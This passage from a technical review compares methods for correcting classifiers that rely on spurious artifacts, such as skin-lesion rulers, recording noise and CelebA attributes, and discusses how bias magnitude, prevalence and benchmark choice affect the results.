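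Pahde and colleagues also used RRR to correct VGG-16 for three natural skin artifacts in turn. F1 on the poisoned sets rose from 61.3 to 62.0 for skin markings, from 59.7 to 63.4 for band-aids and from 60.5 to 64.0 for rulers, while F1 on the original images stayed at about 74. The corrections did not undo each other and caused no other visible harm, but they recovered only about 6, 26 and 26 per cent, respectively, of the F1 lost to the artifacts.

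### Shirt collars and three inserted artifacts

Dreyer and colleagues tested RR-ClArC on three inserted artifacts and one bias already in the data, the link between shirt collars and dark hair in CelebA portraits. This comparison is looser because each artifact belongs to a different dataset. The table shows the share of lost accuracy that each method recovered with VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0, in that order.

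| Artifact | RR-ClArC | A-ClArC | RRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness (planted, diffuse) | 96 / 97 / 77% | 66 / 39 / 29% | 0 / 6 / 16% |
| Hidden bits (planted, diffuse) | 54 / 58 / 60% | 35 / 33 / 46% | 19 / 17 / 27% |
| Timestamp (planted, localised) | 76 / 80 / 85% | 69 / 75 / 81% | 24 / 45 / 29% |
| Collar (natural, localised) | 90 / 44 / 50% | 70 / 12 / 6% | 77 / 43 / 45% |

The collar was the hardest of the four artifacts for both RR-ClArC and A-ClArC to correct in ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0, but among the easiest in VGG-16. With every network, RRR did better on the collar than on either diffuse planted artifact, even though its collar masks came from a CAV and its masks for the planted artifacts were exact. For RRR, which works through masks, an artifact's localisation mattered more than whether it was planted.

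P-ClArC failed badly with both natural and planted artifacts. It cut VGG-16's accuracy on clean portraits from 93.7 to 56.6 per cent, and with the planted bits it cut EfficientNet-B0's accuracy on clean skin images from 84.2 to 19.7 per cent. Testing the method on planted artifacts first would have revealed this danger before anyone tried it on a natural one.

The collar artifact is natural, but the researchers largely chose its frequency. They used a tenth of CelebA's 202,599 portraits and added all the remaining ones in which the person wears a necktie, so at least 39 per cent of the resulting 33,480 images show a necktie. The standard errors on the collar images are fairly large, up to about 3 points.

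### Many weak artifacts at once

Bissoto and colleagues worked with natural artifacts, which lacked most of the convenient properties of planted ones. Earlier experiments had led them to suspect that the background of skin photographs was a source of bias. A network reached an AUC of 0.71 even when a black box hid the lesion and at least 70 per cent of the picture. When they replaced the remaining background with the average background of the training images, the AUC fell to 0.60.

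To find the cause, they labelled 2,594 photographs by hand for seven artifacts: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink markings and patches on the skin. None of them was strongly correlated with malignancy. The researchers suggest that a network may combine many weak correlations into a strong one, or that it may rely on subtle differences in equipment or procedure that people cannot see. They consider the second explanation more probable, though both could be true. If the second is correct, a list of visible artifacts would miss the most important one.

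*Artifact-based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models* (Bissoto, Barata and colleagues, 2022) reports correlations for a larger set of photographs, the strongest of which is about 0.16. If half the lesions were malignant and half the pictures showed a ruler, a correlation of that size would mean that rulers appeared beside 58 per cent of the malignant lesions and 42 per cent of the benign ones. The correlation in the made-up ruler dataset, with its 49/1/1/49 split, is 0.96.

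Such weak links make it hard to measure whether a correction has worked, because a model that stops using them does slightly worse on ordinary test data. Both papers therefore use trap sets, in which the photographs are divided so that an artifact such as a ruler appears with malignant lesions in the training set and with benign ones in the test set. The artifacts are still natural, but a model that relies on them now does badly on the test set.

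In the 2020 experiment, the researchers tried a method called Learning Not to Learn. It trains extra classifiers to detect each artifact from the network's features, and changes the features so that these classifiers get worse. They compared it with simply replacing everything outside the lesion with the average background. These are the AUCs for ResNet-18:

| Training | Trap test | Photographs from another source |
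|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.447 | 0.722 |
| Background replaced | 0.624 | 0.705 |
| Learning Not to Learn | 0.514 | 0.760 |

On the trap test, Learning Not to Learn only raised the model from slightly below chance to chance, and replacing the background worked much better. On photographs from a different source, a collection for training dermatologists, Learning Not to Learn worked better, so the best correction for the listed artifacts was not the best one for new data. This may be partly because a network had drawn the lesion outlines for that collection, which made the replaced backgrounds less exact. Labeling a larger dataset, using deeper artifact classifiers and attaching them at other points in the network brought no improvement.

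The 2022 experiment was more successful on its own trap test. Bissoto and colleagues grouped images by which of seven artifacts they contained and whether the lesion was benign or malignant. This gave 256 possible groups, and they trained a model with Group DRO on those that contained images. AUC rose from 0.58 to 0.68, and to 0.74 when they also enlarged the lesion in each test image and replaced the background with random noise. The same changes to the test images raised the ordinary model's AUC above 0.72, so most of the gain was possible without correcting the model.

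However, the corrected models improved on datasets from other sources only where the images contained artifacts similar to those in the training data. They had apparently learned to ignore the listed artifacts without relying more on medically relevant features. A test with one planted artifact cannot expose this problem, because its poisoned images contain the artifact that the method targets.

### Recent practice

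Researchers still use planted artifacts with all five convenient properties. In *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026) put a watermark (a horizontal stripe, a dotted line or a small signature) on every training image of the digit 6 in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Their method, DictXAI, describes each image as a weighted sum of small stroke patterns and uses attribution to find the patterns that matter to the model. They identified the watermark's patterns by comparing each pattern's heatmap with a perfect mask, then removed the best-matching patterns from the training images and trained a new model.

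On test images where the watermark was equally common in every class, the new model came within 0.7, 0.0 and 0.2 percentage points of one trained on clean data. The perfect mask stood in for human oversight, which would be less exact. The researchers also tried removing many numbers of patterns and measured the result of each on the test set, another advantage that a practitioner would lack.

The experiment was still hard enough to reveal differences between the methods. Four of the five alternatives, all with the same mask, did no better than the uncorrected model on the stripe and the dotted line. They had either damaged the digits along with the watermark or left enough of the watermark for the new model to use. A practitioner cannot infer from DictXAI's success how it would perform with an artifact that has no outline.

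Recording noise is such an artifact. Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, examined five collections of speech recordings, four of which researchers use to detect illness. Microphones, rooms and processing leave traces throughout a recording, these traces vary by degree, and nobody has a list of them. To test for them, the researchers removed all detectable speech, joined the silent stretches together and trained a classifier on these alone. They also tried software that reduces background noise. One of the collections, UCLASS, contains only people who stutter, so there they predicted where the recording took place. These are the F1 scores with features from wav2vec 2.0, a neural network for speech:

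| Collection and task | Full recording | Silence only | Full, denoised | Silence, denoised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO, dysarthria (impaired control of speech muscles) | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| DAIC-WOZ, depression | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| NeuroVoz, Parkinson's disease | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| MDVR-KCL, Parkinson's disease | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| UCLASS, recording site | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

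The evidence is strongest for TORGO and UCLASS, where silence was more informative than the full recording. The tie between the two for depression is weaker evidence than it seems, because about 76 per cent of the people in that collection are not depressed, and a classifier that always answered "not depressed" would score about 0.66. In MDVR-KCL, the silent stretches were of little use with these features. Some of the test sets are also tiny. TORGO has 15 speakers, so a test set of one fifth contains three people. Silence may still contain breathing or faint speech related to the illness, and Jouaiti and Ma do not claim to have identified the source of the signal.

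Neither of the simple remedies the researchers tried removed the artifact. Denoising made the silent stretches of UCLASS less informative, but the classifier identified the recording site from full recordings just as well as before. For TORGO, an attribution method showed that a classifier using 88 standard acoustic measures relied mostly on loudness, which depends on the microphone's position and settings. After the researchers equalised the loudness of all recordings, the classifier relied on other measures, and its score on silence rose from 0.90 to 0.92.

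The standard correction methods have the least support in this kind of case. An RRR mask would cover the whole recording, and a CAV would need recordings without any trace of equipment, which do not exist. Jouaiti and Ma did not test these methods, so how they would perform is unknown.

### The case for planting

The speech recordings also show why experimenters plant artifacts. The classifier's success on silence could come from the microphone, the room, the processing or the patients' breathing, and researchers can't tell which from the data. If they added a known hum to half the recordings of one group, they would know exactly what had changed and could attribute any difference between the results with and without the hum to it.

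Planting an artifact also provides a ground truth for the intermediate steps of a correction. For example, Dreyer and colleagues checked their CAVs against the true direction of the planted artifacts. They had no true direction for the collar, so they had to judge those CAVs from heatmaps. Heatmaps did not reliably show which CAVs were better, since all types of CAV produced similar heatmaps on the planted artifacts despite large differences in accuracy.

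Failures are also easier to interpret when the artifact is planted. When Learning Not to Learn remained at chance on the trap test, the method might have failed to remove the seven artifacts, or the network might have relied on something nobody had labelled. With a planted artifact, experimenters can train a second model on the same images without it to find out the best a corrected model could do. Schnake and colleagues used this comparison to show that DictXAI had almost nothing left to gain.

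Experimenters can also vary the strength of a planted bias while keeping everything else the same. Trap sets offer some of this control for natural artifacts. In their 2022 version, Bissoto and colleagues could set the bias anywhere between a random split and the most extreme split. But they could only rearrange the photographs they had, so the correlation between dark corners and malignancy in the training set went no higher than 0.36.

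Of the five convenient properties, only the experimenter's knowledge of the artifact is inherent in planting, and the other four are just common practice. Dreyer and colleagues planted a diffuse artifact by brightening whole X-rays, and experimenters could also plant several artifacts at once, in every class and to varying degrees. Such a test would keep the ground truth and resemble the skin photographs and the speech recordings much more closely.

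## Choosing test datasets: how strong and common the bias is, and whether benchmarks agree

Experimenters who plant an artifact decide how closely it follows the label and how many samples carry it. Choosing an existing dataset also fixes both properties, but experimenters often measure neither. In *Rethinking Debiasing*, Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose a measure for each property and find that the usual test datasets are extreme on both.

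### Magnitude and prevalence

The magnitude of a feature a measures how much the mix of classes among samples with that feature differs from the mix in the whole dataset. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of the label y:

magnitude(a) = Σ_y P(y) ln [P(y) / P(y | a)]

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The magnitude compares lesions that have a band-aid with the whole dataset. If 90 per cent of both are benign, the band-aid gives no information about the label, and its magnitude is 0.

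Prevalence is the share of samples that carry any feature with a magnitude above a chosen threshold. Both the presence and the absence of an artifact count as features.

The made-up ruler photographs with the 49/1/1/49 split are a typical benchmark in this respect. Half of all the lesions are malignant, but 98 per cent of those beside a ruler are, so the ruler's magnitude is

0.5 ln(0.5/0.98) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.02) = 1.27 nats

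A missing ruler is equally informative, because 98 per cent of lesions without one are benign. Every photograph therefore has a feature with a magnitude of 1.27, so the prevalence is 1.

Suppose that half the lesions are malignant, that 5 per cent of the photographs show a band-aid, and that 90 per cent of these show a benign lesion. The band-aid's magnitude is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51. Among the photographs without a band-aid, 47.9 per cent are benign, so its absence has a magnitude of 0.0009. At a threshold of 0.1, only the photographs with a band-aid count, so prevalence is 0.05.

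Kuang and colleagues show that rare artifacts always behave like this. If a share p of the samples has the artifact, and its presence raises the probability of one class by r, its absence raises the probability of the other class by only r × p/(1 − p). For the band-aid, that is 0.4 × 0.05/0.95, or about 0.02. Presence and absence can both be strongly informative only if the artifact is about as common as the class it goes with and that class is not rare. For example, if 5 per cent of images show a disease, 5 per cent carry a marker, and 90 per cent of the marked images show the disease, the marker's presence has a magnitude of 1.99 and its absence only 0.07.

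For natural data, the researchers looked at the link between gender and skateboards in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and between race and risk level in COMPAS, the output of a commercial tool that estimates whether convicted people will reoffend. At a threshold of 0.1, prevalence was 0.08 in COCO and 0.15 in COMPAS, compared with 1 in the usual benchmarks. However, the link between gender and heavy make-up in CelebA, also natural data, resembles the usual benchmarks in the researchers' plots.

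The threshold also excludes weak biases. With two equally common classes, a feature reaches 0.1 only if about 71 per cent of the samples that have it belong to one class. The strongest correlation in Bissoto and colleagues' skin photographs, about 0.16, would have a magnitude of only 0.013 if half the lesions were malignant and half the pictures showed the artifact. A dataset with many such artifacts would have a prevalence of 0, even if a network relied on them.

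When an experiment plants an artifact in a single class, the other classes never occur with it, so P(y | a) is 0 for them and the magnitude is infinite. Prevalence is usually low, however. For example, Pahde and colleagues' black circle appears in well under a fifth of the skin images. These experiments resemble COCO in prevalence, but they cannot show how well a method works when the link between artifact and class is weaker.

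### Why low prevalence defeats biased helper models

Many correction methods avoid artifact labels by training a second, deliberately biased network as a helper. They assume that the helper learns the easy shortcut and fails on samples that contradict it. One of them, Learning from Failure (LfF), gives each sample x the following weight when it trains the main model:

W(x) = L_helper(x) / (L_helper(x) + L_main(x))

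where L is each network's loss on the sample. If the main model's loss is 1, a sample with a helper loss of 4 gets a weight of 0.8, and one with a helper loss of 0.25 gets 0.2.

This works when the shortcut fits nearly all samples. When prevalence is low, most samples are neutral, meaning they carry no biased feature, and the helper can reduce its loss on them only by learning the real task. Once that loss is low, LfF gives neutral samples little weight, so the main model learns little from the samples that would let it learn the task without interference from the shortcut.

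Kuang and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with coloured backgrounds. They varied how many of the ten colours were linked to a particular digit and how strong the link was. The last three columns of the table give accuracy in per cent on a balanced test set.

| Training data | Colours linked to a digit | Images of a linked colour that show its digit | Ordinary training | LfF | LfF with DiD |
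|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High magnitude, high prevalence | 10 | 98% | 53.4 | 64.6 | 68.0 |
| High magnitude, low prevalence | 1 | 98% | 89.8 | 63.3 | 89.1 |
| Low magnitude, low prevalence | 10 | 50% | 91.7 | 69.7 | 91.2 |
| No bias | 0 | 10% | 94.1 | 70.2 | 93.2 |

LfF beat ordinary training only when the bias had high magnitude and prevalence, as in the usual benchmarks. On unbiased digits, it scored 24 points lower than ordinary training. Three related methods also beat ordinary training when magnitude and prevalence were high, both on the digits and on small photographs with planted image corruptions. In the two low-prevalence settings, all three did worse than ordinary training even on the images that contradicted the bias, which they are meant to help with.

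The last column adds the researchers' remedy, Debias in Destruction (DiD), which damages the valid features before training the helper. Cutting a digit into patches and shuffling them destroys its shape but keeps its colour, so the helper has little except colour to learn from. DiD mostly repaired the harm LfF had done. On digits with one linked colour, it also raised accuracy on the images that contradicted the bias to 90.5 per cent, compared with 85.2 for ordinary training. On the photographs, LfF with DiD remained slightly below ordinary training in both low-prevalence settings.

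The names of these settings do not quite match the researchers' own measure. With ten equally common digits and colours, every colour in the third row has a magnitude of 0.37. In the second row, the nine supposedly neutral colours have a magnitude of 0.29, because each almost rules out one digit. At the threshold of 0.1 used for COCO and COMPAS, prevalence is therefore 1 in all three biased settings. A threshold of 0.5 would give prevalences of 1, 0.1 and 0. So even the low-prevalence tests are more heavily biased than the natural datasets that inspired them. Kuang and colleagues also ran the existing methods with the default settings from the original papers, so some of the losses may come from defaults chosen for highly biased data.

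Helper models can work on natural data. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains one model, then trains a second with extra weight on the samples the first misclassified. It raised worst-group accuracy from 45.6 to 73.1 per cent on CelebA and from 50.9 to 59.5 per cent on CivilComments, a set of online comments in which toxicity is correlated with mentions of certain groups of people. But on MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, it lowered worst-group accuracy from 76.4 to 73.0 per cent.

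RRR and the ClArC methods do not use a helper, so this failure does not apply to them. A rare artifact is difficult for DFR and Group DRO because the minority group is small. In 10,000 photographs with the band-aid proportions above, only 50 show a malignant lesion with a band-aid.

### Benchmarks that rank methods differently

Magnitude and prevalence describe only the data, not the network trained on it. A network that receives only greyscale images cannot use a colour shortcut, however large its magnitude. We therefore need experiments as well as these measures to tell whether a method that succeeds on one dataset will succeed on another.

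The choice of test datasets is a pressing question because researchers keep reusing the same few. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) reports the highest worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA, MetaShift and coloured digits. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) uses Waterbirds, CelebA, skin lesions and two altered versions of MNIST.

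*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest comparison, a test of 20 methods on 12 datasets that involved training more than 10,000 models. Its benchmark, SubpopBench, covers four problems that often occur together: spurious correlations, rare classes, rare values of some other attribute, and attribute values that are missing from the training data. Rebalancing the data for the final classifier raised worst-group accuracy by about 8 points where spurious correlations dominated and by about 12 points where rare classes dominated. It did not improve accuracy for rare attribute values, and it reduced accuracy slightly when values were missing.

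*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared 22 methods on eight benchmarks from SubpopBench to test whether the benchmarks agree on which methods work best. Scores on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated. Scores on Waterbirds were negatively correlated with scores on NICO++, a set of photographs of 60 kinds of object in six contexts such as grass or water. DFR was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++.

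That reversal appeared when the methods had group labels, but not when Yang and colleagues withheld them. Without the labels, DFR was the best method on both datasets, with 89.0 per cent on Waterbirds and 38.0 on NICO++. A likely explanation is that NICO++ has 360 groups, at least one of them without training images, so DFR cannot build a good balanced set from them. Without group labels, it balances the 60 classes instead. Yang and colleagues also do not list NICO++ among the datasets with spurious correlations.

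Chance probably contributes too. The NICO++ test set has about 49 images per group on average, and some groups must be much smaller. In the experiments without group labels, two methods scored exactly 33.3 per cent in every run and another scored exactly 25.0, which suggests that the result depended on only a few images.

Bell and colleagues also report two different winners on Waterbirds, the field's most popular benchmark. Their figure ranks DFR first, but their results table ranks LISA, which trains on blends of two images, first with 86.98 per cent. The figure uses scores published by Yang and colleagues, 91.0 for DFR and 88.7 for LISA, which come from models chosen by their accuracy on the test set. For the table, Bell and colleagues trained new models and chose them on validation data. DFR must have scored at least 4 points lower in these runs to fall behind LISA. The winner therefore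 depended on details of the procedure, though it is unclear whether the change in selection or the new training runs mattered more.

### What makes a benchmark valid

Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a benchmark. Ordinary training must produce unequal accuracies across groups, or there is nothing to correct. Methods must differ in worst-group accuracy so that the benchmark can help people choose between them. The benchmark must also agree with similar benchmarks and disagree with dissimilar ones, a property called convergent validity.

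The third requirement needs a definition of similarity. The researchers use a statistic, K, for how much of a task's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation:

K = log [P(Y_WG | X_WG, M_RW) / P(Y_WG | X_WG, M_ERM)]

X_WG and Y_WG are the inputs and correct labels of the worst test group. M_ERM is a network trained normally. M_RW is the same network trained with each sample weighted by the inverse of its group's size, which makes the shortcut less useful. If the group held a single image, and M_ERM gave its correct label a probability of 0.2 while M_RW gave it 0.8, K would be ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. A value near zero means that reweighting makes little difference to the worst group, and a negative value means that it makes the predictions worse.

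K changed as intended when the researchers altered the datasets. On Waterbirds, it rose when they strengthened the link between bird and background or added noise to the bird, and fell when they added noise to the background. Mutual information, a common measure of how strongly two variables are related, did not change with either kind of noise. K was also 1.32 for both Waterbirds and Citybirds, a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds.

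To measure convergent validity, Bell and colleagues calculated how quickly the agreement between two benchmarks falls as their K values move apart. For Waterbirds, the correlation between method scores drops by about 0.41 for each unit of difference in K. The spreads in this table are standard deviations in percentage points:

| Benchmark | K | Spread between groups | Spread between methods | Convergent validity |
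|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (blond hair) | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG (objects and backgrounds) | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |

ImageNetBG fails all three requirements and MultiNLI fails the third. NICO++ has a K of −0.47, so something other than a spurious correlation makes it difficult, which fits Yang and colleagues' classification. Results at the lower end of the table are less clear because Bell and colleagues set no cut-off values, and MetaShift passes with a spread between methods not much larger than that of ImageNetBG. The high validity of Waterbirds is also probably due partly to Citybirds, which is nearly the same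 test.

### Choosing the benchmark closest to one's own data

Bell and colleagues turn K into a recipe for practitioners: calculate K for the new dataset, find the valid benchmark with the closest value, and use the method that works best there. They tested it by treating each of several benchmarks in turn as the new dataset. They added Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs from around the world, with 42 kinds of object as classes and geographic regions as groups. The alternatives were Group DRO, which had the best average over all benchmarks, and ReSample, which draws equally from every group and had the best average over the valid ones. These are the worst group accuracies in per cent:

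| New dataset | Group DRO | ReSample | Closest benchmark and its best method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.22 | 85.37 | CheXpert, CBLoss | 87.41 |
| CheXpert | 71.82 | 74.21 | Citybirds, ReWeight | 73.95 |
| Citybirds | 89.46 | 88.16 | Waterbirds, LISA | 88.52 |
| Coloured digits | 70.83 | 70.99 | Waterbirds, LISA | 71.09 |
| MetaShift | 75.90 | 80.00 | Coloured digits, LISA | 72.31 |
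| NICO++ | 33.33 | 35.56 | MetaShift, ReSample | 35.56 |
| Waterbirds | 84.79 | 85.57 | Citybirds, ReWeight | 86.68 |
| Dollar Street | 58.65 | 58.81 | NICO++, Focal | 59.25 |

The recipe gave the best result on five of the eight datasets, counting the tie on NICO++, but its average was 71.8 per cent, compared with 72.3 for ReSample and 71.5 for Group DRO. Most of its wins were by less than half a point, and on MetaShift it scored almost 8 points below ReSample. The comparison slightly favours ReSample, which was selected using an average that included most of the test datasets.

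The loss on MetaShift points to a practical problem, which is that even the closest benchmark can be very different from the dataset. MetaShift has a K of 0.18, while its closest benchmark, the coloured digits, has a K of 0.80. Waterbirds had a near-perfect match only because the researchers had made one. Dollar Street is the most realistic test, but its K is low and the gain over ReSample was 0.4 points. Bell and colleagues themselves question whether methods designed for spurious correlations are the right way to address the poorer performance of vision models outside Western countries.

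A more basic objection is that K requires group labels, both to weight the training samples and to find the worst test group. Bell and colleagues acknowledge this, and in their tests K detected the correlation less well as they flipped more of the labels. Anyone who has good labels can try the candidate methods directly on their own data. Calculating K already involves training one of them, since reweighting is a correction method. The recipe therefore saves computing time but no labelling, and it can't be used for a bias that nobody has labelled. K is more useful for judging a published evaluation, because readers can use it to check whether a benchmark's difficulty comes from its spurious correlation.

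Estimating magnitude and prevalence takes fewer labels, because a random sample is enough. The estimates can still be rough when the artifact is rare. Suppose 1,000 labelled photographs from a balanced dataset include 50 with a band-aid, 45 of them benign. The true share of benign lesions among photographs with a band-aid could plausibly be anywhere from 79 to 96 per cent, which corresponds to magnitudes from 0.2 to 0.9.

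### Whether popular benchmarks are easy for a principled reason

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, study the choice of dataset theoretically. They consider data from several environments, such as hospitals. Valid features relate to the label in the same way in every environment, while spurious features relate to it differently across environments, so comparing environments can in principle separate the two. A quantity γ measures how much the spurious features differ between environments.

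Their statistical results hold for a linear model with normally distributed data. If the environments differ only in how the spurious features depend on the label, and that dependence is in fact the same everywhere, no amount of data can identify the valid features. If it does vary, and varies in every spurious direction, the number of samples needed from each environment grows in proportion to

k(d − k) / (|E| γ²)

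where d is the number of dimensions in the data, k the number that are valid, and |E| the number of environments. Halving γ therefore quadruples the samples needed, and a few very different hospitals can be worth more than many similar ones.

Enough data and enough variety do not guarantee success, because finding the valid feature may take too much computation. Zhou and colleagues construct datasets in which an exhaustive search would find the valid feature from a moderate number of samples but would take exponentially long. Any algorithm that succeeded on these datasets in a practical running time would also solve another problem, which the researchers assume is intractable. Better-known conjectures motivate this assumption, but the researchers do not derive it from them. The datasets are also specially constructed worst cases, and the researchers do not claim that typical benchmarks are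 hard in this sense.

The theory also includes conditions that make the problem easy. In one, the correlation between each spurious feature and the label changes noticeably across environments, while the correlations of valid features stay stable. A program can then separate the two by calculating the difference between each feature's highest and lowest correlation with the label across environments. According to Zhou and colleagues, coloured digits, CelebA and Waterbirds roughly meet this condition, because their spurious signals are simple and shift strongly. Datasets with subtler shifts spread over many dimensions may not meet it.

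This would explain why the benchmarks are easy, but the researchers assert it without testing it. In a related experiment on Waterbirds, they reduced the bias shared by all environments from 0.9 to 0. The typical difference in correlations rose from 0.22 to 0.42, and the worst-group accuracy of a method for finding stable features rose from 74 to 86 per cent. But weakening the bias in the training data would improve accuracy under almost any theory, and ordinary training improved too, from 68 to 84 per cent. A direct test would calculate the same differences for natural data such as the X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. If valid and spurious features overlapped there but not in Waterbirds, the theory would explain why success on one does not carry over to the other.

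## Five methods compared on small, strongly biased datasets

Earlier tests of DFR and Group DRO often gave them hundreds of minority samples, and the original tests of P-ClArC and RR-ClArC used artifacts that occurred in only one class. Delzer and Bender compared these four methods and CFKD under harsher conditions. Most minority groups in their datasets had eight training images, and every class contained both values of the spurious feature.

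### The datasets

| Dataset | Task | Spurious feature | Origin of the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | is a small red square dark or bright? | brightness of the background | planted in synthetic images |
| CelebA Smiling | is the person smiling? | opacity of a watermark | planted in real portraits |
| CelebA Blond | is the person's hair blond? | gender | natural feature, proportions set by selection |
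| Camelyon17 | does the tissue contain breast cancer metastases? | pink or purple tint, depending on the hospital | natural feature, proportions set by selection |
| Follicles | has an ovarian follicle started to grow? | size of the follicle | natural feature, natural proportions |

The watermark is in every portrait, and only its opacity varies. Brightness, opacity and follicle size are continuous, so Delzer and Bender reduced each to two values to form groups.

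The researchers made two versions of every dataset except Follicles, each with 800 training and 200 validation images. The symmetric version has the same 49/1/1/49 split as the made-up ruler photographs, which gives a correlation of 0.96 between feature and class. In the asymmetric version, one class splits evenly between the two values of the feature and the other splits 98 to 2. The groups then make up 25, 25, 49 and 1 per cent of the data, and the correlation is about 0.55. In asymmetric Squares, for example, almost all squares on dark backgrounds are dark, but only two thirds of those on bright backgrounds are bright. In both versions, each minority group has eight training and two validation images. They kept the datasets this small because medical data are often scarce.

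The Follicles images come from a test of whether chemicals given to rats harm the ovaries of their female offspring. The valid criterion for whether a follicle has started to grow is the number of cell layers around the egg. There are 776 small and 155 large follicles that have not started to grow, and 117 small and 459 large ones that have, so the correlation between size and growth is 0.62. One table in the paper lists different group sizes, but these four add up to the full 1,507 images and are consistent with the 93 training images the researchers report for the smallest group.

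Delzer and Bender trained one ResNet-18 from random weights on each dataset version and applied all five methods to that network. Before correction, the networks trained on the symmetric versions classified 92 to 99 per cent of the validation images correctly, but their AGA on the test images was only 51.1 to 72.7 per cent.

### Results with true group labels

All methods except CFKD received the true group labels here. Most scores fell when the researchers replaced these with automatically produced labels. Each cell gives AGA and then WGA on the test images, in per cent.

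| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
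| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
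| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |

CFKD had the highest AGA in six of the nine tests. Its average gain was 19.4 points, compared with 14.3 for RR-ClArC, 10.6 for P-ClArC, 6.6 for Group DRO and 4.2 for DFR. On symmetric Squares, it raised AGA from 51.1 to 94.5 per cent.

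The results differ greatly between planted and natural features, which these averages don't show. The next table separates the four tests with a planted feature (Squares and Smiling) from the five with a natural one. For each method, it gives the average gain in AGA and the share of the gap between the uncorrected model's AGA and 100 per cent that the method closed, calculated from the results above.

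| Method | Gain, planted | Gap closed, planted | Gain, natural | Gap closed, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFR | 3.0 | 7% | 5.1 | 17% |
| Group DRO | 7.2 | 17% | 6.2 | 21% |
| P-ClArC | 16.4 | 38% | 5.9 | 20% |
| RR-ClArC | 22.8 | 54% | 7.4 | 25% |
| CFKD | 30.6 | 72% | 10.4 | 35% |

The three explanation-based methods closed about half as much of the gap on natural features as on planted ones, while the two baselines closed slightly more. With natural features, P-ClArC was no better than Group DRO. The harder tasks probably explain part of the fall, since some CelebA labels are wrong and no method could reach 100 per cent on them. But that limit applies to all five methods, so it does not explain why the explanation-based ones lost most of their lead. The planted features, background brightness and watermark opacity, are also simple, and their simplicity may matter more than the fact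 that they were planted. DFR's better result on natural features is partly due to Follicles, where it had 93 images per group to learn from instead of eight.

Gender was the hardest feature to correct. On symmetric Blond, CFKD gained 6.4 points and the other four methods gained less than 2. Delzer and Bender suggest that gender is difficult because a network has to infer it from many simpler features, such as beards, hairstyles and make-up, and eight images can hardly represent them all.

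On symmetric Blond, RR-ClArC raised AGA only slightly, but accuracy within individual groups changed much more. WGA rose from 38.2 to 55.8 per cent, so the group that had been worst improved by at least 17.6 points. The sum of the four group accuracies rose by only about 7 points, so the other three groups must have lost at least 10 points between them. AGA alone does not show this collateral damage. Small changes in WGA on this dataset mean little, however, because the minority group has only 165 test images. DFR's fall from 38.2 to 35.8 per cent, for example, amounts to four images.

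On asymmetric Camelyon17, DFR scored highest at 81.8 per cent, narrowly ahead of P-ClArC and Group DRO, while CFKD and RR-ClArC did not improve on the uncorrected model's 75.4 per cent. Group DRO had by far the best WGA, 75.6 per cent against 60.5 for DFR, so the best method depends on the measure. CFKD lowered WGA from 42.1 to 36.2 per cent.

Delzer and Bender could not find out why CFKD failed there. The counterfactual images looked plausible to them. In some, the cell structure had changed, while in others mainly the tint had. Judging whether the tissue is cancerous takes a pathologist, so they could not tell whether the images or the teacher's answers caused the failure. A practitioner with specialised data could face the same problem.

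### Whether the comparison was fair

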